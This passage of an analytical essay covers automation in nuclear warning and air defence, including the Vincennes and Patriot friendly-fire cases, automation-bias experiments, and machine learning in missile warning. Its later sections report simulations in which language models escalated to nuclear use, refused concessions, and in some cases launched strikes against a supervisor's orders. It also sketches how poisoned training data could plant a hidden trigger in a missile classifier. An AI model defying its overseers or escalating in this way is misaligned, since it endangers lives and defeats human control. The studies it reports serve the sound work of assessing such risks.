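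Problems of communication and succession have solutions that leave the decision to retaliate with people. The United States kept a general airborne in a command aircraft around the clock from 1961 to 1990. Until 1991 it also had command rockets, which were Minuteman missiles carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. They could broadcast a launch order that people had already given. Such measures may fail in a large attack, but a false sensor reading cannot cause them to launch a nuclear strike.

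An article in War on the Rocks raises a different objection. It describes the Soviet system as fundamentally defensive, but notes that a state could use an automatic threat to protect a conquest. For example, Russia might invade Estonia or Poland and threaten nuclear use if NATO intervened. Such a threat would normally be hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction, but automation could make it more believable. An American system might therefore encourage others to build similar systems for purposes the United States would not like.

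### Attacks prevented and launches caused

An automatic system makes people safer only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that without it, the chance of an attack meant to kill the leadership is *a* a year, and that the system would deter a share *s* of those attacks. It would then remove a risk of *as* a year. If it launches by mistake with probability *e* a year, and a mistaken launch is about as harmful as an attack, it makes people safer only if

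*e* < *as*

The true figures are unknown, but suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an attack is one in 10,000 a year. Submarines already deter most enemies, so suppose also that the automatic system would deter one in ten of the remaining attacks. It would then remove a risk of one in 100,000 a year, and to reduce the overall risk it would have to launch by mistake less often than that. By the formula for failure-free tests, engineers would need about 460,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch to show this with 99 per cent confidence.

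If the system is on only during a serious crisis, say once in ten years, the chance of a mistaken launch must be below one in 10,000 per crisis. Engineers would need about 46,000 realistic rehearsals to show this, and even those would not be conclusive because rehearsals lack a real opponent.

A supporter of the system could reasonably choose different figures. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year and the system would deter half of such attacks, the most that can be allowed is one mistaken launch in 2,000 years. With one crisis every ten years, showing that the system meets this limit would take about 920 rehearsals. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many attackers the system would deter that the existing submarines would not. Lowther and McGiffin's argument depends on that number being large, and there is no good way to measure it.

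The same arithmetic favours keeping a crew. Suppose officers would stop nine out of ten mistaken launches but also refuse one order in ten during a real attack. The risk of a mistaken launch falls to a tenth of what it would be without them, while an attacker still faces a 90 per cent chance of retaliation from this system alone. Few enemies would be much more willing to attack at those odds than if retaliation were certain. The weak point is the assumption that officers would catch nine mistakes in ten, which they could do only if they had evidence besides the machine's own report and enough time to use it.

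## Automatic air defence and the human supervisor

Air-defence crews are often the last people who can stop an automatic system from launching a missile by mistake. Armed forces have used these systems in combat and investigated what went wrong, so the crews' record is a better guide than invented figures to how many of these mistakes a supervisor catches.

### What operators see and may do

Aegis is the US Navy's main system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows many objects at once, and its computers give each one a track number and pass the data to operators in the ship's combat information centre. Patriot does a similar job on land for the US Army. Each Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers.

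Aegis and Patriot both let a commander choose how much to leave to the computer. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes four Aegis modes in *Army of None* (2018). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

| Mode | The operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
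|---|---|---|
| Aegis Manual | Directs each engagement | Nothing fires |
| Aegis Semi-Auto | Approves a shot that the computer has prepared | Nothing fires |
| Aegis Auto SM | Takes one last step to fire, after the computer has done more of the work | Nothing fires |
| Aegis Auto-Special | May stop an engagement | The system fires at any target that fits preset rules |
| Patriot semi-automatic | Authorises each engagement | Nothing fires |
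| Patriot automatic | May stop an engagement | The system fires at what it classifies as a threat |

A distracted or confused operator may therefore let an attacker through in the modes that wait for approval, or fail to stop the system from shooting down a friendly aircraft in the automatic modes.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where almost anything approaching would be a warhead, whereas Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but human reactions were too slow for ballistic missiles, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army was pleased with the results, apart from failures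 such as the one caused by the clock error at Dhahran, and came to rely on the mode.

The icons on a Patriot screen show how the computer has classified each track, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a device on a friendly aircraft should answer. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the device may have failed.

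### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed events from the ship's data tapes.

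People made every important decision. Operators identified the aircraft, the force commander agreed to the engagement by radio, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and another crew member pressed the button that authorised the launch.

The first mistake was identifying the airliner as a military aircraft. An operator selected its track as it left the airport and saw an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator's device checked for replies from a small area around the selected aircraft, but this area did not move with the aircraft. For almost 90 seconds, it still covered the airport while the airliner flew away. The weather carried radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

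From take-off until the missiles hit, the ship's main computers recorded only Flight 655's civilian code, 6760, and never a military one. But the operator announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and someone added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens.

Several checks then failed. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, writes in *The Fog of War* that a sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. The room was dark, the two ends of the route were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. The crew sent repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, but the airline pilot was busy with air traffic control and was probably not listening to either. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

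Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He had the crew point a targeting radar at the aircraft. A warplane's crew would probably have noticed the beam and reacted, but airliners do not carry equipment to detect it.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, used his own targeting radar in the same way. He correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing, sent out no fighter signals and did not react to his radar. Cox writes that the captain did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information. His trust in Aegis may have deprived the crew of the Vincennes of the best independent check they could have had.

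### How a climbing aircraft seemed to descend

The tapes show Flight 655 climbing all the way. It was at about 7,000 feet 29 nautical miles from the ship, 9,200 feet at 22 miles and 11,000 feet at 15 miles. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Rogers heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began to report that it was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

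A reused track number may explain part of the confusion. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while another American ship, the Sides, tracked it as 4131. The ships shared radar data, and the computers recognised that both tracks were the same aircraft and kept 4131. They then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

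The tapes give some support to this account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. At that point the number was assigned to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner never went much above 385 before it was hit. A 1992 thesis on the case also supports Rogers on the track number, according to a summary reposted on The Black Vault.

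Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, but someone could still have asked about 4474 by mistake. The reused number cannot explain everything, though, because the petty officer kept reporting a descent while his own console showed a steady climb.

Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had either called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or mixed up the two figures. This is quite plausible, because the aircraft was at 11,000 feet when the reports began, and a series of ranges such as "eleven, ten, nine" would have sounded like a descent from that height. Navy medical specialists proposed another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously distort information that does not fit that belief.

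The crew's memories made the investigation harder. Several crew members clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but that was the height of Flight 655's falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

The display did little to help the crew notice the mistake. Four screens, each about a metre square, showed the captain and his main advisers every track's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude. An operator had to select the track and read its altitude on a small screen at the console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, the operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two. Meanwhile, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and books and loose equipment were falling around the crew.

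### Did the machine fail?

Fogarty found that Aegis worked as designed. He also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. In this case, more trust in the computer would probably have saved the airliner.

The crew could easily have avoided its worst mistake. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats sat beside him with a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not check it because the reports came from people he had worked with and trusted. "I reacted to people", he told the inquiry. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the officer's last report might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft that ignored warnings and kept coming would have looked dangerous anyway.

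Aegis still had design faults if engineers judge it by its purpose and not only by its specification. Its main screens left out the reading that could best distinguish an attack from a normal departure. Its IFF device could show an operator one aircraft's reply while he was looking at another aircraft. Aegis could also reassign a track number to a different aircraft within minutes. Crowe acknowledged part of this when he recommended better displays, although he called the sensor data accurate. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

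The official conclusions deserve some caution, because the Navy was investigating its own officers. Fogarty found no negligence, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Cox notes that the public version of the inquiry omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats. Some other officers thought Rogers had created the danger himself by being too aggressive. If they were right, a better altitude display might have saved Flight 655 but would not have corrected the decision that put the ship there.

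### Two friendly aircraft in eleven days

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and trusted computers that were wrong. Late on 22 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery fired in self-defence.

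The Register (2004) reported that the British inquiry linked the loss to a failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment. It also described the American troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The Ministry of Defence's accident summary added that Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threats in Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

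After that accident, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready.

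Hawley describes how the Patriot interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected position of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The standby order was a sensible improvised interlock, but it left the officer unable to prepare to fire without also giving permission to fire. He could still have destroyed the interceptors in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not. Hawley considers that recommendation unfair hindsight. A chance to abort at the last moment is also a weak form of control, and Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports that most participants in international talks on such weapons want more meaningful control.

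### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Eight engagements definitely succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 missions. That sounds like a tiny error rate, but with only nine real missiles to shoot at, two of the eleven engagements were mistakes:

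2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent

Air defence has the same problem as missile warning, where most alarms were false because attacks were rare. A classification rule that works well against a heavy missile attack can be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses. The military IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share data well enough, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot was also largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

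Hawley is less confident that this would be enough. The Army added checks to its firing procedures and taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events did not go as expected. American air defences had long required "positive human control", much as the Pentagon's later directive on autonomous weapons does. Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having somebody at the console, and he calls a system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

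### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem two decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough. People do the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

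Automation makes it harder for a human supervisor to monitor the machine and to take over from it. Operators who rarely do a job by hand lose the skill, yet they need it most when the machine meets a situation it cannot handle. Monitoring is hard because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. And if the computer is there because it decides faster or better than a person, the supervisor may be unable to tell in time whether it has decided correctly.

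The Patriot missile system fits this argument closely. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing found operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly aircraft had "atrophied". A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

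Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Armies are tempted to cut training when a system seems to work well. Hawley writes that the Army gave Patriot operators less training and used less experienced crews after the system's apparent success in 1991.

Simulators can replace some of the missing practice, but they are much less useful for situations nobody has foreseen, which is where a human supervisor can contribute most.

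### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Investigators cannot tell from accidents how common it is, because they rarely study cases where an operator caught the machine's mistake. Experimenters can estimate it by planting errors in the output and counting how many people notice.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

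The aid failed to alert students to six events. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of these events, while students who had only the gauges noticed 97 per cent. On six other occasions the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

These students stopped about one bad recommendation in three, while the hypothetical launch officers in the earlier calculation stopped nine mistaken launches out of ten. Trained officers with lives at stake should do better than students in a laboratory, but the students had a second source of information that was always correct, which officers often lack.

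Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, many received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

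The result suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make operators worse supervisors by giving them confidence without much understanding. But the study compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that any one person would follow the same pattern during training. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and their wrong answers put no lives at risk.

Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, while the others scored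 85 per cent. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these doctors scored about 23 percentage points lower on those cases.

The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, so time pressure is not the only explanation for automation bias. However, the trial was small, and both groups received advice, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better without it. Advice that is usually right may improve the average result even if people follow it too often when it is wrong.

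### Training, displays and time

In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt found that warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong recommendation from an automated aid, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed. Two people working together did no better than one, so adding a second officer is a weak safeguard if both rely on the same screen.

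Better displays are more promising for errors like those on the Vincennes. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF device that follows the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested marking a track as ascending or descending. These changes do not depend on anyone staying alert for hours, and they put contrary evidence where a busy captain is already looking. They would have helped the Patriot crews less in 2003, because those crews' displays accurately showed a classification that was itself wrong.

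People can also do great harm by waiting. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. A radar operator noticed that the jet's targeting radar had locked onto the ship and asked to send a warning, but an officer told him to wait in case the jet turned away. The ship never fired at the jet, and two missiles hit it, killing 37 sailors. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision in 1988.

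Some attacks leave too little time for anyone to approve each shot. A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile beyond the horizon. If the radar is *h* metres above the sea and the missile is *m* metres above it, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can normally detect the missile is about

4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*)

A radar at a height of 16 metres can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it comes over the horizon, roughly 25 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in about 82 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second in about 27. The crew must detect the missile, identify it and launch an interceptor early enough to meet it at a safe distance. If ten missiles arrive together, a crew that approves each shot separately will probably fail.

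Hawley accepts this case for automatic fire despite his criticism of Patriot. He thinks crews may need to give the computer wide freedom against a large missile attack, and that operators who distrust it too much can be overwhelmed. He thinks operators should learn from experience when the system is reliable and when to look more closely.

Automatic fire is much easier to justify against a missile that will hit the ship in half a minute than against an unidentified aircraft in crowded airspace. But the computer has to distinguish between them, and in March 2003 a computer misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile. Commanders can reduce that risk by restricting automatic fire to targets whose speed and path no aircraft could match, but this may let slower weapons through. They can also create safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended.

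Tight human control can make air defence too slow. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

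## Machine learning in warning and command decisions

In March 2003 a Patriot computer mistook a British Tornado for a missile, partly because its classification rules were too broad. Engineers could read those rules afterwards and narrow them. They usually cannot do this with a machine-learning program, because no person writes its rules. Engineers give the program many examples, and it adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers fit the examples. It may then recognise objects better than any written rule could, but the basis for each answer is spread across all those numbers.

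### What is in use and what is planned

The most direct official evidence is a statement to Congress on 17 March 2026 by Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. He called AI and machine learning "integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help staff analyse and interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The statement is evidence that the command uses these tools to analyse data, but it does not establish that a learned program sorts missile warnings or recommends targets. Some of the data may also relate to the command's duties outside nuclear forces, such as electronic warfare.

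In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp said that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and that most of the effort was going into planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. The only nuclear use they named was cyber defence of the command and control networks.

Most of the evidence on machine learning in missile warning concerns systems in development. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was building machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence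 and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project shows that a learned classifier now processes sensor data before it reaches the officers who assess a warning. Current systems are partly automatic, and people still interpret their output.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command and control relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. The strategy also includes a plan to link nuclear command and control to the new network. These plans suggest that, if both go ahead, officers responsible for nuclear weapons will receive information that a machine-learning program has already filtered. Progress may be slow, since in 2025 the GAO was still recommending a framework to guide the investments.

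Even less is known about other countries. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how the American and Chinese militaries are integrating AI is "a well-kept secret". The lack of public evidence for a particular use of AI is therefore only weak evidence that the use does not exist.

### Faults that nobody wrote

An engineer who suspects a fault in a hand-written program can look for the line that departs from the requirement. A learned missile classifier also has a requirement, to report missiles and nothing else, but it is far too vague to check against the classifier's millions of learned parameters. The training examples serve as most of the specification, so an omission from them has much the same effect as a mistaken requirement.

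No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so a warning system has no real attacks to learn from. Satellites have recorded many test flights and space launches, which show what the flame of one rocket looks like. Designers have to simulate hundreds of rockets at once, and what else would be happening in the sky and on the radio during a war.

A simulator contains only what its designers thought of. Let *g* be the share of real situations that it leaves out, *e*₁ the system's error rate in situations like the simulated ones, and *e*₂ its error rate in the rest. The real error rate is

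(1 − *g*)*e*₁ + *g e*₂

If the test cases come from the same simulator, testers measure only *e*₁, the error rate in situations the simulator covers. Suppose the system is wrong in one simulated case in 100,000, the simulator omits one real situation in 1,000, and the system gets half of those wrong. It will be wrong about 51 times in 100,000, roughly fifty times as often as the tests showed. Running another million simulated cases would not change the number of errors from the omitted situations.

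In 1960, the Thule radar raised a false alarm when it picked up echoes from the moon. If its designers had trained a classifier on simulated echoes, the moon would have been missing from both the training set and the test set, so the classifier could have scored perfectly on the test and still raised the false alarm.

Learned systems can also give very confident answers about inputs unlike any in their training. Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities. With two categories, missile and aircraft, let *d* be the amount by which the missile score exceeds the aircraft score. The probability of a missile is then

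*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

The two probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier cannot report that the object is neither. In the simplest classifiers of this kind, *d* grows in proportion to the input. If an echo gives a *d* of 3.5, the classifier reports a missile with 97 per cent probability. An echo twice as strong gives a *d* of 7 and a probability of 99.9 per cent, even if no training example was nearly that strong. Larger networks can make the same mistake. Engineers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs, but they can test it only on the unfamiliar inputs they think of.

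An enemy might also tamper with the training data, a risk that Kimball lists. Suppose someone adds a few hundred false records in which missiles with an unusual flicker in their flame are labeled "harmless". The program may learn to ignore any missile with that flicker. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because ordinary missiles lack the flicker. The enemy could then build missiles that have it. Similar tampering could make a program report an attack in response to a signal that an enemy can produce at will.

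There is no agreed way to inspect a learned program for such faults. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with a problem inspectors faced under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when they had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside. A detector that measured neutrons from the warheads solved that problem. Researchers are trying to work out how networks reach their answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. The count of failure-free hours also has to start again each time a network is retrained.

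### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the public debate concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, although nobody is known to use them to authorise nuclear strikes. Researchers have tested how the models act when put in charge of imaginary countries.

Rivera and colleagues ran an early study of this kind in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model played the leaders of invented nations, who could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model simulated the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, though peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are now long out of date, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 2025 in twelve newer models, some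 of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

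| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or above | Strategic threat or above | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models and crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six open-ended roles. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in all eight games and won six.

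News coverage turned this into claims like the Axios headline *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Much of the coverage cited a figure of 95 per cent, which refers to two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signals and threats. Payne gives 95 per cent, or 20 of 21 games, both for games in which the two sides signalled and for games with tactical nuclear use.

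The second figure may be too high. Payne scores tactical use at 450 and a strategic nuclear threat at 850, and appears to count any action above 450 as crossing the tactical threshold. A player who made the threat without using a nuclear weapon would therefore be included. One Claude player described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

Two of the three all-out nuclear wars also resulted from the rules, under which random accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and an accident turned each into all-out war. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its ironic title from this result and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. The objection is sound for the frequency of all-out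 war, because accidents could only make an action more aggressive and Payne set how often they happened. It does not apply to the players' refusal to make concessions, which no accident caused.

The prompts probably also encouraged some of the aggression. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini's players then wrote about using a reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

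Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's games on a larger scale. The closest follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses single questions instead of games. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varies the country in charge and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The escalation questions offered five choices: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

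Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from counting games instead of choices. His games averaged about 16 turns, which gave the two players some 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

The rest of the difference could come from the deadlines, the scoring or the way the players provoked each other.

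In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, which is a more useful finding for anyone thinking of asking a model for advice. Some of this variation was avoidable, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes models vary their wording. But a setting that forced the same answer every time would only hide how weakly the model favoured it. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect a real difference between countries or merely what people write about North Korea, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two because it has no correct answers.

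*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models are evidence about models, but only weak evidence about how human leaders would behave. It also suggests that models escalate because of the text they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, language models have the same problem as a classifier trained in a simulator, because their training material also leaves out much of what matters.

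The simulations cannot show how likely a real system is to recommend a nuclear strike, since no government is known to give a model such a role with such instructions. They also had no human players, so they cannot show how much of the escalation came from the rules. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The nuclear simulations do show that a model that seems cautious under one set of conditions can act very differently under another. GPT-5.2 did so when it faced a deadline, and a missile warning also leaves very little time for a decision.

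### Fewer false alarms and more minutes

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether would be "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be very useful for detection and warning, but thinks the decision to launch must remain with the president.

Agahi describes several ways machine learning could help. Analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of sensor data during a crisis. A program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor from unusual readings. In the thirty-minute timeline for launch on warning, detection and assessment took six minutes. Software that halved that time would give the president sixteen minutes instead of thirteen. But the extra minutes don't help the president if the software saves them by cutting short the officers' checks.

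Better filtering would also make each alarm more informative. With the invented figures used earlier, one sensor would detect 990 attacks in 10 billion hours and give about a million false alarms. Suppose that a learned filter removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and passes 99 per cent of the real ones. The chance that an alarm is real then rises from 0.1 per cent to

980 ÷ 10,980 ≈ 9 per cent

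That is a large improvement, but the system would miss ten more attacks. Officers would also get a false alarm only about once in 114 years instead of once in fourteen months, so when one came, nobody on duty would ever have seen the system make a mistake. Although about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, automation bias would be strongest when an alarm came, which is when it could do the most harm. To counter this, commanders could run regular false-alarm drills, as long as they kept them off the live screens.

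A separate test site and ordinary error checks, both simpler than machine learning, were enough to address the faults behind the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Machine learning is more promising for interpreting ambiguous natural signals, such as the difficult lighting that misled the Soviet satellites in 1983, if its training data include similar conditions.

### Assurance, opacity and machine summaries

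Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) attributes the absence of a catastrophe largely to conservative engineering, with simple designs and little software in critical functions. She argues that these systems require the most rigorous development methods, which rules out "unassurable technologies like AI".

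She also warns that a helpful feature can cause an accident even when no part fails. A Navy pilot once aimed at the aircraft in front of him, as planned, and tried to fire a dummy missile. His aircraft's software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody had known about the feature.

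AI has become far more capable since 2019, but better performance does not answer Leveson's objection, which is about whether engineers can justify their trust in a system. Her rule is most convincing for software that could create or suppress a warning. It seems too strict for a tool that helps technicians find a worn sensor during maintenance, because they can inspect the sensor themselves and the warning system works without the tool. Cyber defence falls between these cases, because a program that only reports suspicious traffic is easy to check, but one that can disconnect a command post might cut communications in a crisis.

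Jack Shanahan, the retired general who rejected an American dead hand in 2019, wrote in 2025 that current language models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for work such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. He also feared that using AI to combine many sources into one picture could give leaders false confidence in that picture.

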